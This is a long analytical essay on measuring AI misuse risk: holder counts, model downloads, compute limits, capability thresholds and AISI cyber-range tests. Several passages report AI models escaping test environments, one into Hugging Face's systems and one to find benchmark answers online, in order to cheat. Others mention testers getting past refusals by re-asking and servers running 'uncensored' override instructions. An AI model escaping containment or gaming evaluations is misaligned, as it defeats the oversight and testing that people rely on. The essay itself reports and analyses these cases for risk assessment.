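Nobody knows the real values of *m* and *q*, and history helps little. A catastrophe with a 6% chance of happening each year would still have about a one in twenty chance of not happening in fifty years, so even a long quiet period rules out only fairly high risks. A quiet record also can't separate the three quantities. Perhaps few people have been able to carry out such an attack, or perhaps many have been able to and almost none wanted to. A model that increases *N* is much more worrying in the first case. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that bioterrorism has been extremely rare mostly because of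 technological limits, and that many people would be motivated if the means were widely available. This may be right, but Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* warns that the barriers to biological attacks are hard to identify, and that it is even harder to know whether AI is lowering them.

Extrapolating from the sizes of past attacks gives an estimate of risk without counting holders. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* uses a power law in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor, about three for biological and chemical terrorism. If there is one attack a year, the annual chance of one that kills more than five billion people is about 0.0014%. With the values of *m* and *q* above, about 140 capable holders would produce the same chance. If a new model raised that number to 14,000, the estimate based on holders would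 rise a hundredfold, but the estimate based on past attacks would not change until more attacks had happened. The paper itself calls the power-law method naive, and the method does extrapolate very far from a record of mostly tiny attacks.

### When the assumptions fail

The catastrophe formula relies on three assumptions that are not quite true: holders are independent, they are equally inclined to attack, and the threshold is sharp.

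Holders who rely on the same model are not independent, because a mistake in its advice could make them all fail. Suppose the advice is equally likely to be good, which makes *q* 0.2, or useless, which makes *q* zero, so the average is still 0.1. With 10 million capable holders, the chance of at least one success in a year falls from 63% to 43%. The expected number of successes remains one a year, because good advice would lead to two on average. Reliance on a shared model therefore reduces the chance of any catastrophe but makes repeated catastrophes more likely.

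One attack can also lead to another. The US Department of Homeland Security's bioterrorism risk model assumes that a terrorist group will plan to keep attacking until somebody interrupts it. In a US National Academies review of the model, one reviewer objected that the department had used the wrong formula for the expected number of follow-up attacks. If a group had an even chance of succeeding again after each success, each group that succeeded once would carry out two successful attacks on average, including the first. Other people may also imitate a successful attack, which would raise *m* for everyone.

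Differences in intent can affect risk more than the number of capable holders does. Ten groups that each have a 1% chance per year of attempting the attack, and a 50% chance of succeeding if they try, together produce a 4.9% yearly risk of a successful attack. With the values used above, about 500,000 ordinary capable holders would produce the same risk. People who work hard to gain a dangerous ability are probably more likely than average to use it, so the first few capable holders may add more risk than the next few thousand.

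A person's *m* is also not fixed. The National Academies review also criticises models that give each path to an attack a fixed probability, since an intelligent attacker picks whichever path best serves their aims. *Dual-Use Research and Technological Diffusion* suggests that "low tech" methods may be especially attractive to bioterrorists. A barrier to one method may therefore move some attempts to another, so the total risk would fall by less than separate calculations for each method imply.

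The holder's intent may not be the one that matters. In July 2026, according to CSIS, OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained information that helped them cheat. OpenAI had not set out to attack Hugging Face. For a holder whose models act that autonomously, *m* has to include the chance of an attack that nobody ordered.

Treating the threshold as a sharp line may be the most misleading assumption, because people just below it have some chance of success. Suppose that 1,000 people are above the threshold and a billion are below it, that those below would succeed once in 100,000 attempts, and that everyone has the same one in a million chance of trying each year. The people below then add a risk of about 1% a year, a hundred times as much as the people above. If they would succeed only once in a billion attempts, they would add just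 0.0001%, and leaving them out would make little difference. The number of capable holders is a good measure only where the chance of success falls steeply below the threshold.

### Many weak actors or a few strong ones

*Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models biological attacks with a gradual threshold instead of a sharp one. An actor must pass a series of steps between forming the intent and causing a biological event, and the chance of passing each step rises with the actor's power along an S-shaped curve. The chance is low for weak actors, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off for strong ones. Power follows a power law, so weak actors are far more numerous, but the likely perpetrator of an attack in this model is still a powerful actor. If fewer steps are necessary, weaker actors can quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source.

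A simplified example shows why. Suppose a state laboratory has a 90% chance of passing each step and an amateur has a 10% chance. Suppose also that there are 100,000 amateurs for every laboratory, and that each amateur is as likely to try as each laboratory.

| Steps | Laboratory's chance of success | One amateur's chance | Likelier source of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 53% | 1 in 1,000,000 | The laboratory, by about 5 to 1 |
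| 5 | 59% | 1 in 100,000 | The amateurs, by about 1.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 81% | 1 in 100 | The amateurs, by about 1,200 to 1 |

Removing one step barely helps the laboratory, but it makes each amateur ten times as likely to succeed. An AI model that performs one difficult step could therefore change which actors pose the greater danger, and counting copies of the model would not reveal that change.

Sandberg and Nelson also find that when some steps are harder than others, the hardest one is the main limit on success. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) applies a six-step version of their chain to AI. It tentatively rates the planning and information steps as already easy, and the physical work of making and testing an agent as hard. Help with an easy step matters much less. Raising its success rate from 90% to 99% increases the overall chance of success by a tenth, while raising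 a hard step's rate from 1% to 10% multiplies that chance by ten. A chatbot that only makes information easier to find may therefore add little, even if it does this very well.

Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, objects that learning how a new agent would spread in the real world is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times as difficult as the steps before it, and that neither AI nor modern biotechnology removes this barrier. If he is right, people with few resources cannot produce a globally catastrophic agent, however many of them have access to the tools. Governments should then use intelligence agencies to look for large research programmes and worry less about controlling access for huge numbers of people.

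Montague presents this as a correction to Sandberg and Nelson, who he says find most of the danger among numerous weak actors. But in their abstract they name powerful actors as the likely perpetrators, so the disagreement is smaller than he suggests. His argument also covers only new agents that can spread widely, not smaller attacks, and he reached his enormous ratio by reasoning, not measurement.

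The lack of data is a more serious objection to the risk chain. *Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* concludes that the numbers needed to quantify the steps are not available. The chain's probabilities and consequences also affect each other, since a more severe disease may be harder to obtain but may also provoke a stronger public health response. In the example above, the answer reverses between five steps and six. If experts can't agree on how many real barriers there are, governments can use the model to understand why the answer might change, but not to decide which actors to fear.

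Who the likely attackers are matters for policy. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, if they are few and sophisticated, scientists can share dangerous information that is easy to discover, because the attackers probably know it or will soon find it themselves. If they are many and unsophisticated, publishing even this information can be risky. Nelson has since argued, with the former US defence official Rebecca Hersman, that AI companies concentrate too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states and organised groups. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes their argument approvingly. A single count of capable holders would not distinguish between these kinds of attacker.

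### When almost anyone could do it

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what would happen if a very large number of people had a dangerous capability. He imagines that physicists had discovered a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Most people would never want to use one, but some would, whether from hatred, delusion or curiosity, or to extort others. Bostrom uses the term "apocalyptic residual" for those who would act to destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to such an undeterrable group, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

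His figure of one in a million is a share of the population, not a yearly chance, but the arithmetic is similar. Among a million capable people chosen at random, there is a 63% chance that at least one belongs to that one-in-a-million group. Among three million, the chance is 95%.

The number of capable holders the world can tolerate depends on how much damage each can do. Bostrom thinks civilisation might well cope if five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, but would probably not survive more than a few years if the same effort could produce a disease that killed billions.

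He thinks changing people's motives would not help much. Even if someone could halve the apocalyptic residual, he estimates that the risk from such technologies would fall by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many destructive people a catastrophe would require, and that the number could lie anywhere across several powers of ten with roughly equal probability. Halving the residual moves it by about 0.3 of a power of ten, which removes about 10% of the risk if the uncertainty covers three powers of ten and about 5% if it covers six.

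Bostrom's argument from numbers does not apply to nuclear-armed states. He points out that a few states able to launch a first strike would be less alarming if only one in a million such actors would choose to. The danger comes from incentives, such as the fear that an enemy will strike first, that can make ordinary leaders willing to attack. With so few holders, *m* matters much more than *N*, and another nuclear state could reduce the risk if its weapons made everyone more cautious.

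Bostrom's conclusion depends on a technology that is both extremely destructive and very easy to use, and the strongest objection is that nobody has shown that one is coming. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is moving in that direction and warns of the downsides of relying too heavily on governance. Bostrom treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

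He also assumes that capable people are a random sample of the whole population, which makes sense for a bomb that anyone could build at home. It makes less sense for a harm that takes years of training or a team of trusted colleagues. People who can get that training or assemble that team may be less likely than average to want mass destruction, and their colleagues may notice if they do. His argument therefore gives the strongest support for counting capable holders when the harm requires almost nothing besides the model.

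### One large holder or a million small ones

Suppose a company runs a million instances of a model, and a million people run one instance each. Every holder, including the company, has a one in a million chance of turning malicious this year. The expected number of instances used maliciously is one in both cases, so the expected loss from fraud is the same.

The company and the million separate people have very different distributions of outcomes. The company will almost certainly do nothing wrong, but if it does, a million instances will work together. Among the million people, there is a 63% chance that at least one turns malicious, but less than a 1% chance that five or more do. The million people are much more dangerous if a single instance is enough for a catastrophe, but only the company can carry out an attack that needs thousands of instances working together. The company can also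 make repeated attempts, which may raise its chance of success.

Neither measure fully captures the difference in misuse risk between the company and the million individuals. The holder count is one for the company and a million for the individuals, which helps in judging how likely an attack is but not how large it could be. The copy count may not help with either, because the company could run all its instances from one stored copy, and the million people could all be customers of a service that also stores just one.

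### A threshold that rises

Better defences can reduce the number of capable holders without removing any copies of the model. When computer users fix the flaws that an attack relies on, the attack requires more ability, and attackers who were only just good enough fall below the threshold. Vaccines can similarly raise the threshold for a biological attack by making it harder to cause a given amount of harm.

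Defenders can use the same models as attackers, so the spread of copies may help raise the threshold. CSIS reports that AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 fixes in a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. After the July attack, Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events in hours instead of days.

Defenders may still lose. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) argue in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* that attackers often have an advantage, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. The threshold also varies between targets. Thousands of people with the same model may be able to attack a clinic that takes a year to install fixes, but few of them may be able to attack a bank that installs fixes within a day. For computer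 attacks, *N* therefore needs a separate value for each type of target.

The timing of misuse depends partly on who develops a capability first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes an "access effect", where falling training costs let more actors reach a given level of performance, from a "performance effect", where the same spending buys a better model. When a smaller developer reaches a fixed threshold, the largest developers may already be far above it. If they have used their lead to strengthen defences, a model at that threshold may no longer be capable enough to cause the harm.

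Bernardi and colleagues argue that rules based on an absolute level of capability would cover a growing number of small actors, perhaps eventually individual citizens, while rules based on performance relative to the leaders may remain more practical. But a relative rule makes sense only if defences improve, because otherwise a model far behind the leaders can be just as dangerous as it was when it was new.

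### Copies just below the line

Counting copies is most informative when many of them fall just short of a threshold. Suppose 10 million people have downloaded a model that isn't quite good enough for some catastrophic attack, and 500,000 of them have everything else they need. Another 1,000 people are already above the threshold because they have better models. With the earlier values of *m* and *q*, the yearly chance of a successful attack is 0.01%.

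Then somebody publishes a way to make the downloaded model more capable, and it passes the capability threshold. The number of capable holders rises to 501,000 and the yearly chance of successful misuse to 4.9%, even though nobody has made another copy.

The number of capable holders gave no warning of the jump. The number of copies did, but it overstated the danger, since only one in twenty people who had downloaded the model could use it for the attack. A better warning would be the number of people who would become capable if the model improved by a given amount. Estimating that requires knowing how many people have a copy, what else they have, and how far the model is from the threshold.

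## Counting copies of AI models

Nobody knows how many copies of any popular open-weight model exist, because people can store a copy without telling anyone. Researchers count things that leave a trace, such as downloads from Hugging Face or servers that answer requests from the public. These counts show fairly well which models are popular, but they are a much less reliable measure of how many people have a copy.

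### Downloads

In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) counted model downloads using Hugging Face's internal logs, which several of them could access as employees. They found 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models of all kinds, from chatbots to image generators, between June 2020 and August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total.

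*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracks a much smaller group of about 1,500 prominent language models and defines a download more loosely, as any request to the server that hosts the model files. Its cumulative total rose from 339 million in March 2025 to 2.04 billion in March 2026. Chinese models accounted for 1.15 billion, American models for 723 million and European models for 163 million. The report also gives a total of more than 3 billion for the models it tracks over the whole period. The 2.04 billion figure is the sum of the three regional series, and Lambert and Brand filtered the earlier data to remove suspicious spikes, which may explain some of the gap.

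Both totals count downloads, not copies. Software developers often set up automatic tests that fetch a model every time somebody changes the code. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a program for running language models, whose tests download a small, old model that hardly anybody uses. A test that fetches a model ten times a day would add 3,650 downloads a year under Lambert and Brand's definition and 365 under the one-per-day rule, yet it might leave no lasting copy. To limit this, Longpre and colleagues base many of their results only on downloads within a year of a model's creation. This removes a lot of automatic traffic, but it also removes downloads by people who deliberately use an older model.

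Other errors make the count too low. A bank that downloads a model once and installs it on 10,000 computers adds one download. Cloud companies keep their own copies and serve customers from those. Hugging Face also doesn't record downloads from other sites, such as ModelScope, or copies that people pass on by disk or file sharing. Lambert and Brand acknowledge these gaps but find that their other usage data correlates strongly with downloads. This is a good reason to trust their ranking of models, but it doesn't help much in estimating the absolute number of copies, since every model's total could be wrong by a similar factor.

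Downloads are also a poor guide to the spread of the strongest capabilities. In December 2025, CAISI judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking to have been the most capable Chinese model at its release. A month after that release, it had only 10% as many downloads as DeepSeek's R1 had at the same age, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. Small models, those with fewer than 10 billion weights, make up about three-quarters of the downloads in Lambert and Brand's data. In February 2026, six small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 series had about as many downloads as all the models from OpenAI, NVIDIA, Mistral, Moonshot and two other developers combined. Total downloads could therefore double without any more people getting a model that is dangerous in a new way.

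### Derivatives and missing safeguards

A derivative is a model made by retraining or otherwise adapting a published one. Lambert and Brand count derivatives using a Hugging Face tag in which uploaders can name the parent model. They leave out derivatives with five or fewer downloads. By February 2026, models based on Qwen made up 69% of new derivatives.

The count misses derivatives whose makers keep them private or don't fill in the tag. It can also include junk. Lambert and Brand attribute an odd jump in June 2024 mostly to spam that got through their filter. They exclude versions that have only been repackaged to run on ordinary computers, which avoids counting the same model twice, but those may be the versions that people with laptops use. Longpre and colleagues found that three groups specialising in repackaging accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads.

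For misuse, it would be more useful to know how many derivatives lack the original safeguards. The parent tag doesn't show this, because it records which model a derivative started from, not what the retraining changed. There is a little evidence from SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a survey of internet servers that found at least 201 with standard "uncensored" instructions telling the model to ignore its restrictions. The survey covered only instructions that servers revealed, so the true number is higher. These instructions also leave the model file unchanged, so the same copy can run with them at one time and without them at another.

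Even a complete list of models advertised as unrestricted would miss some models with weakened safeguards. Retraining, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safeguards while leaving its performance intact, Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in joint guidance described in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*. Some people will therefore have a less restricted model without having looked for one, and it won't be labeled as such.

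### Servers open to the internet

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on your own computer. It normally accepts requests only from that computer, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys, a company that scans the internet, found 175,108 computers exposed this way in 130 countries.

Far fewer machines were available at any one time. The researchers saw 36% of them only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the activity. A home computer whose internet address changes may also appear as several machines. But the scan could not find anyone who kept Ollama's default setting, and it didn't look for other programs. This method probably misses most private use, because a careful user has no reason to let strangers connect. Counting machines also understates the number of copies, since a typical machine had two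 or three models and a few had 20 or more.

Counts of exposed servers depend heavily on how researchers scan. AI Productivity's *25,000 Ollama Servers Left Open to the Internet, 30% in the EU* (2026) reports that a researcher found about 25,000 exposed servers in April 2026, and presents this as a 22-fold increase over the 1,139 that the security group Cisco Talos had found seven months earlier. But the period SentinelLABS covered included the Talos scans, and the core group of servers it observed was alone about 20 times larger than the Talos count. Much of the apparent growth must therefore come from differences in method.

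### Users of closed services

Companies that run closed models have better records, because every customer has to go through them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI has around one billion users worldwide. But a user is not always one person. A banned user may return with a new account, and a business with one account may build the model into an app that serves thousands of people.

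Unlike cumulative downloads, the number of people using a model can fall. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers. They all lost access at once, without Anthropic having to delete any copies.

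### When another copy stops mattering

Counting copies is most informative before a model is released, when a single stolen copy can matter a great deal. The first public copy matters even more because anyone with an internet connection can then get the model.

After a model is publicly released, the number of copies mostly reflects backups, automatic tests, curiosity and convenience. Somebody who wants the model for an attack can get it whether there are a thousand other copies or a million. More copies make the model harder to suppress, but it is usually hard to suppress within days of release anyway. A higher count may also show that more people are interested in the model, although by then a survey of how people use it would be more useful.

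The total also can't show when people stop using a model, because it includes copies that are no longer used. Meta's Llama models had 476 million cumulative downloads by March 2026. Yet Lambert and Brand report that Llama's share of the text processed by the ten leading open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models, fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero a year later. People still used Llama elsewhere, since SentinelLABS found it to be the most common family on exposed servers, and Longpre and colleagues warn that OpenRouter's customers are not typical.

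Counting running instances is a much better measure than counting stored copies. Every instance needs chips, and chips are expensive, so even a model that everybody has can do only a limited amount of work. We can roughly estimate this limit.

### How many instances a stock of chips can run

Kimi K3 is too big for a single chip, so operators spread it across a group of them. The number of instances is

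instances = complete groups of chips × tasks each group can handle at once

Lambda, a cloud company, ran K3 on a group of 16 NVIDIA B200 chips. The group handled 32 requests at once and produced about nine tokens a second for each, which is slow but usable for a program working unattended. Umans AI's *Kimi K3 from day zero* reports a more efficient arrangement on the same number of chips, with enough memory for about 150 long sessions. Treating each request or session as one instance gives a range:

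| B200 chips | Complete groups of 16 | Instances at 32 per group | Instances at 150 per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 32 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 62 | 1,984 | 9,300 |
| 10,000 | 625 | 20,000 | 93,750 |

One stored copy is enough for every row of the table. The range is wide because operators can run more instances at lower speed, and because sessions can stay open in memory without all producing text at full speed. Dividing a chip's published throughput by the speed each user gets can overstate the number of instances. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B200* (2026) reports 3,976 tokens a second per chip when each user gets 50. Dividing these gives about 80 instances per chip, more than the table shows, but the total appears to include text that the model reads as well as text that it writes.

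Instances also do different amounts of work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* avoids this problem by comparing the number of tokens AI systems process in a day with the number a person effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. The result is about 7 million "digital workers". This estimate depends on how many tokens a person is assumed to process, and it applies only to tasks that the systems can already do. It still measures capacity better than the number of sessions does, because a fast instance counts for more than a slow one.

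### Is hardware scarce enough?

Anyone who wants to run K3 on a huge scale would struggle to get enough hardware. At 32 instances per group, 10,000 simultaneous instances would require about 5,000 B200 chips. SemiAnalysis puts the retail rental price at $2.60 per chip per hour, so renting them would cost roughly $13,000 an hour. Few criminal gangs could pay that for long, and a cloud company would probably notice such a large customer.

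The limit is much looser for a single determined group. Hyperstack, another cloud company, served K3 on 32 older H100 chips for $64 an hour, or about $46,000 for 30 days, even though the H100 is not on the model's official list of suitable hardware. Most hobbyists can't afford that, but a state or a successful ransomware gang can. Moonshot recommends twice as many chips, so its recommendation is not a good estimate of the minimum a holder needs.

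The world has plenty of chips for small operations like this. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts the global stock at the equivalent of around 20 million H100s. Thirty-two H100s are about one 600,000th of that. No realistic shortage would reliably keep such a small share from everyone who might misuse it.

A few companies own most AI computing capacity, which helps with enforcement. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of it at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. If all five refused to host a dangerous model, its users would have far fewer places to run it. But the other 29% would be equivalent to nearly six million H100s, using the same estimate of the global stock. The five companies also rent out much of their capacity and can't always tell what a customer is running.

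A single skilled attack may need only a few instances of K3, so hardware costs limit it much less than they limit high-volume misuse. But high-volume attackers have a cheaper option than renting thousands of chips.

### Models that run on a laptop

A smaller model can avoid most of the hardware limit. A model with 8 billion weights takes up about 4 gigabytes if an operator compresses each weight to four bits, or half a byte, and many laptops have enough memory for that. K3's files are about 390 times as large.

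Small models are widely used. Longpre and colleagues found that the median downloaded model in 2025 had 406 million weights. The mean was about 20 billion because a minority of users download very large models. On the exposed servers that SentinelLABS found, models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common, and 72% of the formats used four-bit compression.

Small open models are also improving quickly. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the size needed to average 35% across six tests fell roughly tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that high scores don't prove a model is useful and that some developers may have tuned their models to the tests. But a tenfold drop in size would let a model that needs a small server run on an ordinary computer, so even a much slower real trend would matter.

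Puri also estimated how much computing power an attacker would need for harmful campaigns such as disinformation, targeted phishing, voice cloning and faked images. He based the size of each campaign on a past case and assumed that the attacker used models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware. Ten V100s, an older type of data-centre chip, would provide more computing power than even his high estimates, and would cost thousands of dollars second-hand.

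The estimate covers only computing power, and Puri concedes that nobody has fully shown that models this small are good enough to carry out the campaigns. A gang would also need victims' contact details and a way to collect the money. Still, a lack of computing power is unlikely to stop the gang.

The number of copies reflects usage better for models this small than for K3, but download counts are also least reliable for small models. Lambert and Brand warn that automatic tests and repeated downloads inflate these counts the most. Exposed servers complicate this further, because an attacker can send work to somebody else's computer without having a copy or paying for electricity.

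### What the law counts

Under the European Union's AI Act, a model's number of registered end users is one of the criteria the European Commission should consider when deciding whether to designate a general-purpose model as a systemic risk. The other criteria, listed in Annex XIII, include the model's size, the computing used to train it and its results on capability tests. The annex also presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

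This mixture is sensible, because a widely used model can cause widespread harm even if it isn't the most capable one. But registered users are much easier to count for a closed service than for an open model. Someone who downloads K3 and runs it privately doesn't have to register with Moonshot. A count of Moonshot's registered customers would therefore leave out the people the company can't monitor or cut off.

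The United States tried to limit hardware instead. In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that capped exports of advanced chips to most countries. It exempted about twenty countries, according to *Biden administration unveils global AI export controls*, a LessWrong forum post. The rule also restricted exports of some closed models' weights but excluded models whose weights were already public. Another LessWrong post, *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues that this left most open development outside the controls.

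A cap on chips effectively caps the number of instances. If a country could import 50,000 H100s and ran K3 on groups of 32 chips, it would have 1,562 groups. At 32 instances per group, it could run about 50,000 instances at once, no matter how many copies of the model its citizens had. But customers in that country could still rent chips elsewhere.

The government has since rescinded the rule. Its June 2026 order to Anthropic required a licence for access to two named models instead of limiting the number of chips a country could have. A licence requirement can work for a closed model because the developer controls access. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce risk from open-weight models, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

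Lower chip limits would not solve the problem of small models. Puri compared the harmful campaigns with legitimate tasks such as predicting protein structures, transcribing customer calls and training recommendation systems. Each legitimate task needed more computing than any of the campaigns, so a limit low enough to stop the campaigns would also stop the legitimate work.

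## Testing whether a model has crossed a capability threshold

Counting capable holders requires defining a threshold and testing which models can bring people over it. AI companies write most of the thresholds, and government institutes run some of the most demanding tests. Both the thresholds and the tests leave a lot of room for judgement.

### How two companies define their thresholds

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, defines two levels of cyberattack capability, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating complete attacks on "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if, given suitable tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems "without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise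 and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses CB-1 if it can significantly help people "with basic technical backgrounds" make and use known weapons. CB-2 concerns helping expert teams with new weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes.

OpenAI's levels describe work that the model can do, so a tester can check them by letting the model attack a simulated network. Anthropic's describe how much a person gains from the model, which is harder to test because nobody can responsibly let volunteers produce a chemical or biological weapon. The four thresholds also affect the number of capable holders differently. A model at High might create few new attackers and mostly let existing ones attack more often, while one at Critical could turn anyone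 able to start it into a capable holder. Crossing CB-1 could add many beginners, while crossing CB-2 could add a few much more dangerous teams.

OpenAI's models went from below High to Critical in less than a year. In December 2025 the company warned that upcoming models might reach High, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*. Its models' success rate on practice hacking challenges had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November. As a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High from its launch in February 2026. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), it named GPT-6 Astra as its first model at Critical.

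In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, even though the model without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and the threshold is about significant help to strong actors. Mythos 5 may have fallen short because its help did not extend to new and far more destructive weapons, or because the help was not significant enough. The wording of the threshold doesn't settle which weapons or how much help would count.

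### Getting closer without getting there

A model can score higher on a test without bringing anyone over a threshold. CSIS compares an actor's capabilities to a ladder and the difficulty of causing a harm to the height of a gate, regardless of how severe the harm would be. A model can add rungs to the ladder without the actor reaching the gate. A skill becomes dangerous only when it materially weakens an obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm.

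Suppose 10,000 people lack only one skill needed for an attack, and another million lack both that skill and a laboratory. A model that supplies the skill creates 10,000 capable holders. A later model that scores twice as high on the same skill may create none, because the other million still have no laboratory.

CSIS therefore wants evaluators to report much more than a score. They would specify the harm, the actor, what the actor already has, the bottleneck that the model eases, and the physical and human constraints that remain. They would also report whether defenders gain from the same ability. This is good advice, but it multiplies the work, because one model would need separate results for a novice, a criminal gang and a state. Most published tests measure only what the model can do by itself.

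### AISI's graded tasks and simulated networks

AISI has two kinds of cyber test. Its narrow tasks each test a specific skill, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. AISI grades them by the experience a person would typically need:

| Level | Typical experience | Tasks in the comparison set |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background but little security experience | 18 |
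| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years in cybersecurity | 25 |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 |
| Expert | More than 10 years | 8 |

A model gets five attempts at each task, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The grades show roughly whose skills a model can match, which is closer to a capability threshold than a single average is. But there are only eight expert tasks, so solving one more raises the expert score by 12.5 percentage points.

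A model that can do the separate parts of an attack may not be able to put them together. AISI's second kind of test, the cyber range, is a simulated network that the model must attack from beginning to end. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 computers and a 32-step route to the target, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

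By July, four publicly available closed models had finished the range, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The strongest of them finished in six or seven out of ten attempts. The leading US models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps. Kimi K3, which finished once, averaged 17 steps, and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, averaged 11.

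The two kinds of test can rank the same model differently. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, at all four levels, but only about as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. AISI gives the ranges less weight in this comparison because it has only a few of them. AISI also can't tell from a model's progress whether the model got stuck because it lacked the skill for the next step or because it lost track of a long plan. The difference matters when counting capable holders, because a person supervising the model could easily fix the second problem.

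### What the simulated networks leave out

Finishing "The Last Ones" is weaker evidence that a model could attack a real company than it sounds, because the model starts with access to the network, the network contains deliberate weaknesses, and nobody is defending it. The test doesn't penalize a model for setting off alerts, but a real company may have software that blocks suspicious activity and staff who investigate alerts.

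AISI addressed some of these omissions with Zero Energy, a range that took five months to build and has no planted route to the target. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, with modern access controls and automated protection on its computers. AISI expected no model released in 2026 to get through, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

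Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. The two successful models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools. AISI had not seen models do this on its earlier ranges. These results are consistent with OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra Critical.

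Zero Energy still has no human defenders, and AISI turned off one standard Windows protection because it didn't work well in the simulation. A network misconfiguration also let the models skip an intended obstacle. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. It still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments, which seems right because many organisations are much easier to attack than Zero Energy.

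AISI tested the models with safeguards off and did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The results therefore show what the models can do, but not how many of OpenAI's customers could get them to do it.

### How effort changes the result

A model's measured ability depends on how it is tested, including how long it is allowed to run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. If AISI had stopped every run after 24 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra would still have passed more than half the time, but GPT-6 Astra would not. An evaluator using that limit could have reported that only GPT-6.2 Astra had crossed the threshold.

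Giving models more tokens doesn't always change how they compare. When AISI raised the token limit on its narrow tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. So a modest token budget may be enough to rank models, even where it is too small to show whether any of them can cause a particular harm.

Better tools and human guidance can also improve a model's results. AISI expects that they would have done so on Zero Energy, and describes its findings there as a minimum. It probably also underestimated GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro slightly, because it did not tune its methods to them. When V4-Pro refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by asking again a few times.

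Some errors make a model look more capable than it is. In August 2026, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment and found a benchmark's answers online (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A score obtained this way does not measure the skill the benchmark was meant to test, although the escape is evidence of a different skill.

Once testers have ruled out cheating, a success is strong evidence that a model has an ability, but a failure is only weak evidence that it doesn't. This matters most for open-weight models, because testers may have a few weeks before a release, while people who download the model can try new tools and training methods on it for years.

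### When ten attempts amount to skill

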